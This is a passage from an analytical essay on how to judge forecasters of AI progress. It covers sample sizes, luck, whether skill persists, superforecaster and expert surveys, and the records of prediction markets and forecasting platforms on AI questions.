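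A second remedy is to compare people who answered the same questions. Mellers and her coauthors let forecasters choose their questions, so someone could have improved a raw score by picking easy ones. They therefore standardised the scores within each question, dividing each person's distance from the average score by the spread.

Scores should also allow for when each prediction was made. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, showed that accuracy improved steadily over the last twelve weeks before a question closed, as news came in and some outcomes were ruled out. A commentator who revises a prediction a month before the deadline is answering an easier question than one who committed a year ahead. After 80 questions, a statistical model that allowed for timing and for differences between questions, together with personal traits and activity, accounted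 for 57 percent of the variation in people's later skill. When simple averages replaced the model, the figure was 34 percent.

### How many questions it takes

Even on identical questions, a better forecaster can lose to a worse one by bad luck. The standard calculation for how many questions a fair comparison needs is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* ÷ *d*)²

where *d* is the true difference between two people's Brier scores and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference from question to question, a measure of how much it jumps about. The 1.96 limits false alarms, so that two equally good forecasters would appear to differ only 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that is really there.

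If *s* is 0.2, detecting a true gap of 0.05 takes about 125 independent questions, and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 784.

A gap of 0.05 between two forecasters' average scores is large. Suppose each event in a series has an 80 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80 percent while the other always says 55. The true gap between their scores is 0.0625, and the question-by-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. Even though the second forecaster is off by 25 percentage points on every question, it would take about 80 questions to show reliably that the first is better.

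With fewer questions, the worse forecaster often gets the better score. If the true gap between two forecasters' scores is 0.05, this happens about one time in ten after 25 questions and one in five after 10. Hardly any public figure in the AI debate has 25 settled predictions with probabilities attached. Even the State of AI Report's 69 graded predictions had no probabilities.

To find talented forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people and at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and then select the top 2 percent of participants.

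In the data Himmelstein and his coauthors studied, once as few as 20 questions had settled, people's past performance predicted their later accuracy better than intelligence tests and other personal measures did. But their measure of past performance included how many forecasts a person had made as well as how accurate they were, and until about 40 questions had settled, the number of forecasts was the more useful predictor. Someone who keeps returning to a question and revising the answer is probably taking it seriously, and a listener can see that before enough questions have settled to judge the person's accuracy.

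### Correlated questions and lucky guessers

The figures of 125 and 784 assume independent questions, and questions about AI progress are not independent. For example, two people might forecast whether AI will reach given scores on 20 benchmarks by the end of a year, one expecting fast progress and the other slow. If somebody finds a much better way to train models that March, most of the answers may turn to yes together, and the person who expected fast progress will win on nearly every question. Those wins mostly reflect one disagreement about how fast AI would progress that year.

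A rough correction divides the number of questions *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between the score differences on any two questions. Even with *r* at only 0.1, 125 questions carry as much information as about 9 independent ones, and 784 carry as much as about 10. Adding more questions of the same sort would never raise that number above 10. Predictions from different years and about different things, such as chip exports, court rulings and employment alongside benchmark scores, would help. The 14 misses out of 16 on Metaculus need the same correction, because they would be strong evidence of overconfidence if they were independent but weaker evidence if they came from a few shared surprises.

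A further problem is that when many people make predictions, some can do very well by luck alone. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average about one of them will get all ten right. Longer tests don't entirely solve this. If 1,000 equally skilled forecasters answer 125 independent questions, and each forecaster's score on a question differs from the group's average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the luckiest will typically finish about 0.058 ahead of the average. This lead is larger than the gap that 125 questions are supposed to detect. A test of that length is enough to compare two people named in advance, but not to judge someone picked because they did best.

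Famous forecasters are nearly always picked out in this way. Thousands of people have predicted where AI was heading, and the public hears about those whose predictions later looked right. The label "superforecaster" similarly went to the top 2 percent of participants in a tournament. The forum post *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* points out that every tournament has a top 2 percent, so naming that group doesn't show that its members are a separate kind of person.

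The way to separate skill from luck is to choose the apparent winners on one set of questions and then score them on another. If the first result was luck, they will fall back to the average. Ideally, the answers to the second set are not yet known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as collecting forecasts on open questions, waiting for the answers, and then scoring the forecasts.

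### Whether skill lasts

Tetlock's study of political experts, which found little skill overall, ran from 1987 to 2003. Its questions covered events up to five years ahead, including whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that all the experts did worse than simple algorithms, including one that extended the trend in each case.

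Arb's staff went back to Tetlock's 2005 book and found that the "dilettantes" who matched the experts were people with PhDs working outside their own area, and that undergraduates did far worse. Tetlock's study therefore doesn't show that experts know no more than amateurs, though people often cite it as proof of that.

Some of Tetlock's experts were also consistently better than others. Those who were better calibrated inside their specialty tended to be better calibrated outside it (a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for discrimination was 0.31. Experts in greater public demand tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33, which is a problem for anyone who follows the AI debate through the media.

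The best evidence that skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran. Between 2011 and 2015 it competed in a forecasting tournament organised by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three months. Mellers and her coauthors studied 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. On average, each volunteer answered 121 of the 199 questions. Their mean Brier score was 0.30 on the scale that runs to 2, whereas giving even odds on everything would have scored 0.53.

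After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted about 15 questions each. On the remaining questions, over two years, the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart on average. This is consistent with the sample-size calculation, because one person's score on 15 questions is very weak evidence of skill, but much of the individual luck cancels out when the scores of 100 people are averaged.

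Part of that gap may come from circumstances. The researchers had randomly assigned some people to work in teams or take a short course in probability, both of which improved accuracy, and most of those people kept their advantage into the second year. Kokotajlo says that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the abstract of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* says they avoided the expected fall towards the average two years running. But the project had put them into elite teams after choosing them, so some of their continued success may come from having better colleagues rather than from talent.

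Estimates of how strongly one year's accuracy predicts the next vary. Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 across all forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's leaderboard ranks in successive seasons. For those who traded in the project's prediction markets, measured by earnings rather than Brier scores, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. When researchers randomly split the questions from the same seasons into two halves, the correlation was 0.75. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the lower figures are closer to the situation of a listener who has last year's record and wants to know about next year.

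In a later IARPA tournament, Himmelstein and his coauthors found a correlation of 0.36 between accuracy on the first 94 questions to settle and accuracy on the next 94. In the COVID-19 tournament in England, there was almost no correlation between accuracy in the two rounds, though only nine people took part in both.

A correlation of 0.4 means that someone who finished two standard deviations better than average should, as a best guess, finish 0.8 standard deviations better than average next time. With a correlation of 0.65, the best guess would be 1.3. Skill therefore persists, but a listener should still expect the top performer of one season to be much closer to average in the next. How much weight to give a particular person's claims also depends on what else the listener knows.

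### The claim about intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. People have since repeated this as proof that talented amateurs beat professionals. Arb's review traced the claim to the source usually cited for it, an unpublished analysis by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, and found that the analysis doesn't support the popular version.

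Goldstein's team compared error scores on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method scored 0.15, about 35 percent lower than the 0.23 scored by the analysts' internal prediction market. That method combined answers from a large pool of forecasters, not just superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result towards 0 or 1. The analysts had only a market with few trades. The project's own market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse.

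The researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, which is the lucky-guesser problem again. They replied that several other methods came within 2 percent of the winner. A commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, added that the analysts may have been answering questions outside their expertise. For example, a specialist in the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the rouble.

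<br>

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasts, largely conceded the point. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wrote in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They argue indirectly, pointing out that a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well the following year as the combining method that had beaten the analysts. This is suggestive, but the two results come from different years and different sets of questions.

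The 35 percent may come more from how the organisers combined the answers than from who gave them. Comparing a platform's combined forecast on AI with one researcher's remark in an interview would have the same flaw, because averaging many people's answers usually improves them, whoever the people are. Arb found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3 percent better. On a Brier score of 0.20, that is a gap of 0.006. With the spread assumed earlier, detecting that gap would take nearly 9,000 independent questions, though fewer if the two crowds mostly agreed.

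## How superforecasters and AI researchers have done on AI progress

Superforecasters earned the name mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Their record on AI is shorter and worse. AI researchers have sometimes done better, but both groups have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

From 2021 to 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI's scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems. According to Sarma and colleagues, progress at first exceeded almost everything that either AI experts or superforecasters had thought likely. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters, who worked on a platform called Hypermind, still underestimated progress, and by more than anyone else in the comparison.

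### The 2022 tournament

The most careful direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so only some of the experts were AI specialists.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions within their own group. The organisers then merged the groups, let them argue, and asked for forecasts again. They offered prizes for accuracy on the questions due in 2024 and 2030. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months neither group had materially shifted the other's forecasts.

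By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four of the AI questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
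| The score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave two to four times as much probability to the outcome on every line. The same general improvement in language models lies behind all four outcomes, so the weight of evidence is probably closer to that of one or two questions. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The evidence still favours the experts, though they too thought the Olympiad result very unlikely.

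### Why the two groups tied anyway

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Green technology helps to explain this. Both groups overestimated its progress, the experts by more. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

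So in both fields, the superforecasters expected less technological change on these questions than the specialists did. That made them less wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture but more wrong about AI. Someone who looked only at the overall score would not know which group to prefer on a question about AI.

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology and underestimated it in AI. Part of the reason may be that cheap hydrogen and carbon capture depend on large plants, which companies and governments often announce years before anyone builds them. A forecaster who relied heavily on these announcements would have been too optimistic. An AI company, by contrast, can raise the best score on a benchmark the day it releases a model.

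Individual superforecasters and AI researchers also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and the "no change" rule gets a nearly perfect score on those. Others were about quantities that change slowly, for which a trend line is hard to beat.

The participants did have some skill. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

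A tie over 38 questions is also fairly weak evidence that the groups are equally good. With the spread assumed in the earlier sample-size formula, 38 independent questions would reliably reveal only a gap in Brier scores of about 0.09 or more, which is very large. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relation to how likely people thought human extinction was.

### Researchers asked about their own field

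The experts' lead on the AI questions suggests that knowing the field helps. But AI researchers have a longer record in the surveys by AI Impacts, the forecasting project Katja Grace built up, and that record is very uneven.

In 2016 Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry as well as the best humans. Scott Alexander checked the answers for Asterisk about six years later. By his count, the median date was too late for six milestones and too early for another six, which showed no obvious bias in either direction. The researchers correctly predicted 2023 for the essay.

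In the summer of 2022, Grace repeated the survey with the same wording and mostly different people. This time AI reached nine milestones before the median predicted date and none after it. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon. AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

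Alexander suspects that respondents were doing much the same thing in both surveys, although one looks so good and the next so bad. He thinks that people asked about a task that sounds hard but not impossible name a reasonable-sounding number of years, perhaps five or ten, without working out a date. If they had been predicting fixed dates, those dates should have stayed the same between the surveys unless there was news, and the fast progress of those years should if anything have moved them earlier. Instead, the median prediction slipped by three years in the six years between surveys. A guess of "six or seven years" was about right for essays in 2016 but far too long by 2022.

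If that is the explanation, luck accounts for much of the good result in 2016, and a policymaker who saw that result and then trusted the 2022 answers would have done badly.

The researchers of 2022 were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would master first. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only 0.1 or 0.2. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't when Alexander wrote. Making all their dates earlier wouldn't correct this poor discrimination, because the order would stay the same.

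Wording made a large difference too. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061, but when the question asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. Respondents who had thought the matter through would not have given answers 77 years apart to such similar questions.

The 2016 answers also now look badly wrong on mathematical research, which nobody could score in 2023. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, while those who answered in 2022 expected it in 2037. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who has scored about 18 months of forecasts, including his own, says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

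He also reports the worst miss of all. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median prediction.

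Most of the people who answer these surveys work on some narrow part of AI and may never have needed to think about when AI would do research mathematics. They know much more than outsiders about how the systems work, but that doesn't mean they have thought much about timing, and a short survey gives them little reason to start.

### The monthly panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose question about "rapid" progress caused the confusion described earlier, is an attempt to improve on past surveys of AI researchers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Since June 2025 the panel has answered five or six questions roughly every month, and it is due to continue for at least three years. Each question comes with background data and written criteria for how it will resolve. Experts get up to $2,000 a year for taking part and can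 win prizes for accuracy based on proper scoring rules, whereas past surveys mostly paid the same regardless of the quality of the answers.

The first three rounds drew on 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The typical superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, about twice as long as the typical expert and three times as long as the typical member of the public.

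About 28 percent of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of those invited, and people at the leading AI companies were less willing to take part. Murphy and her colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the main results hardly changed.

Only a small part of the panel's forecasts have come due, but AI has already overtaken several of them.

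| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
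| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | Experts 10%, the other groups similar | OpenAI's solution in September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When the panel first forecast it, the best score was 19 percent, and fewer than a quarter of the experts expected AI to reach 90 percent by the end of 2030. AI reached 90 percent in a little over a year. Todd, a panel member who expected faster progress than most, had forecast 97 percent for 2030. He remembers giving 32 percent for the end of 2026, but the panel was asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he has probably mixed up a date. This is a small example of why people shouldn't score their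 own forecasts from memory.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult programming problems. When the panel answered, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert did not expect the best score to reach 33 percent until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon afterwards. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent.

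The panel's forecast was too low, but by less than the percentages suggest. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so a forecast of 14 percent amounts to predicting that the best model would solve two.

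The task-length question uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times human experts on software tasks and finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, so all three groups expected it to at least double by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already more than the public's median for December. Todd had said 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

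The wording of the question makes forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems harder to judge. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many people with low forecasts noted that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize. They thought this made a date of 2027 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. So some of the experts who said 10 percent or less were partly forecasting how long the award would take. Others doubted that AI could do the mathematics, writing that such problems needed deep new concepts and that current systems could only apply known techniques.

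Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Those with low forecasts tended to ignore such statements or dismiss them as corporate talk. A rival company published a solution to that problem, Navier–Stokes, about two months after the year and a half had passed. Discounting anyone with something to sell would have misled a listener in this case.

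Todd's comparison also includes one misleading underestimate. Most panelists expected generative AI to assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. But Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey had given panelists a starting value of 2 percent, from an early draft of a study. The revised study implies about 4.1 percent for November 2024. The panelists had therefore expected use to double, but it rose by only about 40 percent from the corrected starting point. They may have overestimated growth and still forecast too low a figure because the survey gave them the wrong baseline.

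### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd's explanation for his own errors probably applies to many other people. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible at the time, but the new trend continued. Many of the misses are therefore the same mistake about the pace of progress, repeated across benchmarks.

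His second reason is a mistake in arithmetic. When scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them instead of adding a fixed number of points. If a score goes from 2 to 4 percent in a year, adding two points each year gives a forecast of 10 percent three years later, while doubling the score each year gives 32 percent. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

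Superforecasters also seem to have learned. In the panel's first three rounds, they mostly agreed with the experts, and where the groups differed, the experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026, this had partly reversed. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Among people who answered in summer 2025 and again nine months later, superforecasters raised their rating of AI's likely impact on society by 0.39 points on a scale that goes up to 10, while experts raised theirs by 0.20.

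That means the 2022 tournament may not be a reliable guide to superforecasters' current forecasts. Anyone who still adjusts those forecasts upwards because the earlier ones were too low on MATH and the Olympiad may be correcting an error that the superforecasters have already corrected.

The panel also gives a reason to look at individuals before groups. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few of those were statistically significant. Individual experts, though, disagreed widely. About half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between people, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty. It is therefore hard to predict someone's forecasts from the fact that they are an economist or work for an AI company. The panel should eventually show which members deserve more trust,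 but many more of its questions must resolve first.

### Forecasts that were close, or too high

Not everyone underestimated AI. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains developments in AI, invited people to forecast the following year, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so the group was far more bullish than the public or the expert panel.

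Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on several benchmarks. They forecast 40 percent for FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7. On RE-Bench, which tests AI on machine-learning research problems and where a score of 1 matches a human expert, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88 percent against an actual 80.9), and too low for computer use (60 against 72.6) and cybersecurity competition tasks (62 against 82).

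The FrontierMath forecast deserves slightly less credit than it first appears to. The best score was 2 percent when the survey opened, but OpenAI soon reported 24 percent for its o3 model, and people who answered later could take that into account. Still, the group was about right overall, with errors in both directions.

The respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the survey than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could be chance. This makes it less likely that the results simply reflect a good year for people who are bullish on AI. Both groups were interested enough in AI to fill in a long forecasting survey for fun. They were also forecasting only a year ahead, and Epoch AI's reading of their explanations suggests that many extended existing trends.

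They did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. OpenAI had a published scale for the risks its models posed, and respondents forecast whether its ratings would rise in three areas. The median answers were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but a wrong forecast matters most for the weapons rating, and most respondents had thought AI would not give non-experts that much help.

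They also underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting value explains part of this error. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting value. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did.

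A trial by METR in early 2025 is the clearest case of experts expecting too much of AI. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects and randomly allowed or barred the use of AI on each of 246 tasks from those projects. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and specialists in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of nearly 40 percent. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent.

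The trial covered a small group working on code they already knew very well, with the tools of early 2025, so it didn't measure AI's effect on programming in general. In a February 2026 update, METR said that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, though METR could no longer measure the effect properly, partly because many programmers didn't want to do tasks without AI. The forecasters were still wrong, because they were predicting the result of the original trial. That result is also a reason to be cautious about relying on users' own impressions of what AI can do for them.

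The forecasters in these comparisons generally expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, but they were often right that the economy would take longer to change. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there haven't been any. An expert who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics therefore isn't necessarily underestimating its effect on jobs.

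The prediction isn't impressive, because assuming no change would have given the same answer. The panel has made a bolder forecast about employment. The median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2 percent between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the recent trend continued.

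## How forecasting platforms, markets and AI forecasters have done

Anyone who doesn't want to choose between superforecasters and AI researchers can look up a forecast that combines many people's judgments. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets publish probabilities on thousands of questions, each with a date and criteria for settling it, so their records are much longer than any commentator's. AI systems now answer the same kinds of questions, and the best of them do about as well as the best people. The record is worse on questions about AI itself.

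### How a crowd's opinions become a probability

Metaculus participants enter probabilities rather than placing bets, and they can change them at any time. The site takes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight, so one extreme forecast hardly changes the result. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, participants assign probabilities across a range of possible values. They earn points for accuracy, partly by comparison with others on the same question, and some tournaments also pay prizes.

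A prediction market produces its forecast through trading. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the usual contract, which pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 percent expects to make 10 cents on each contract bought at that price, and buying pushes the price up. Traders can therefore profit by correcting a wrong price, but someone who thinks the price is right has no reason to trade.

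The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that people who bet more have more influence on a market's price, so the price is not the traders' average belief. The price also comes without reasons, so an outsider can't tell whether the buyers studied the question for a week or saw a rumour on social media.

Having money at stake doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. In the intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters, researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to trade in markets and others to state probabilities. One of the researchers reported in Scientific American that, when suitably combined, the stated probabilities had errors 10 to 20 percent smaller than the markets' forecasts across almost 300 questions.

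### Where prices mislead

A market with few traders can show an implausible price because nobody has bothered to correct it. Traders often bet the largest sums on politics. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* attributes a November 2024 spike in betting to the $400 million bet on Donald Trump's inauguration and the $327 million bet on a disputed election in Romania.

Still, there is little evidence that more money makes a market's prices more accurate. Decker's *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026) found no systematic tendency for larger markets to be more accurate. That comparison is hard to interpret, because people may bet more on events that are hard to predict. So Decker also looked at what happened when Polymarket traders won a bet and put their winnings into other markets they already followed. In the short run, the extra money changed neither prices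 nor accuracy. He thinks the prospect of a large market may still attract better forecasters, an effect his test couldn't detect.

Disputes over wording are another problem. *Time* magazine named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025, and UC Irvine's *The limits of prediction markets* (2026) describes the uproar over which bets, if any, should pay out. Traders in a market like that have to forecast the ruling as well as the event.

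Market prices can mislead when an event is far off, even if the contract is clearly worded. Suppose a contract on an event five years away costs 5 cents, and a trader is sure the event won't happen. Betting against it costs 95 cents and returns $1 five years later, a gain of about 1 percent a year. If the market pays no interest, the trader would do better with a savings account, so the price may stay at 5 cents even though hardly anyone thinks the event is that likely. This matters for AI risk because people in that debate argue about small probabilities of distant events.

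Prices long before an event also tend to be too close to 50 cents. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found this pattern on Kalshi and Polymarket, two real-money markets, and showed how to correct for it. After correction, a price of 70 cents for a political contract a week before the outcome means about an 83 percent chance. On Kalshi, large political trades needed more correction than small ones. With the same kind of correction, 70 cents means about 81 percent in trades of over 100 contracts, but only 73 percent in trades of a single contract. The evidence for such a gap on Polymarket was too weak to rely on.

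Markets also reward people who already know the answer. Norwegian officials investigated a surge in bets on María Corina Machado in the hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026). Someone at an AI company could bet on a release date they already know. That would make the price more accurate, but a good record built on leaks doesn't show that a market can predict things nobody knows yet.

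### One million forecasts

*The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October, is the largest test of these platforms. It examined about one million resolved contracts and questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, which uses play money. The questions covered 12 domains, and the forecasts ranged from hours to years ahead.

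The forecasts were very well calibrated overall, and according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), this broadly held across platforms and in many domains. Calibration was good by a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Accuracy kept improving after that, mostly because the forecasters got better at telling which events would happen.

The exceptions were in areas where people are especially likely to act on forecasts. The platforms gave probabilities that were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections, according to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language article from the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il. Technology is much broader than AI, so this doesn't show that the platforms' probabilities were too high for AI.

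Decker objects that calibration is the wrong thing to measure, because a market could give every team in a league a 50 percent chance in every match and be perfectly calibrated.

That is a fair criticism of the headline result, but markets also had consistently better Brier scores than the other forecasts Decker compared them with, except for bookmakers' odds on sport. In geopolitics, they beat a system built at Uppsala University to forecast combat deaths.

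A more serious problem is that errors can cancel out. Suppose events priced at 60 cents happen half the time in one domain and 70 percent of the time in another. If the two domains are the same size, the combined figure is 60 percent, and the market looks perfectly calibrated at that price. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) makes this point about combining data across subjects and time horizons, and cites earlier work that found especially large biases in weather markets.

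A million forecasts also provide far fewer than a million independent pieces of evidence. For example, a market on tomorrow's highest temperature may have a separate contract for each temperature range, only one of which can pay out. For someone deciding whether to trust a platform about AI, a few hundred questions about AI are more relevant than a million about other subjects.

### The platforms' record on AI

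In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of where each true answer fell within the range of outcomes Metaculus had forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased, the answers should fall above the middle of the range about as often as below it.

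The 69 answers showed no bias overall, partly because opposite errors cancelled out. AI did better on benchmarks than Metaculus forecasters expected. Computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected, and economic measures such as technology companies' share prices may have too. When a forecast was too high, it was usually much too high, with the true answer in the bottom tenth of the forecast range.

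The analyst was cautious about concluding that AI improves quickly in tests while little changes outside them. One of the computing questions was about the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT appeared or soon afterwards.

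Metaculus was less accurate on these AI questions than on others. Its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 across all numerical questions. A score of 0 means a forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range, and higher is better. About 30 percent of the AI forecasts were no better than that even spread, despite the prize money. Having more forecasters on a question didn't help, although every question had at least 25. Forecasts about two years ahead weren't clearly worse than those for the coming year.

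Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament, a mix of the site's best and experts on AI safety, did better. They averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, with no sign of bias. Eleven questions are too few to show that these forecasters were more skilled, and their questions may have been easier.

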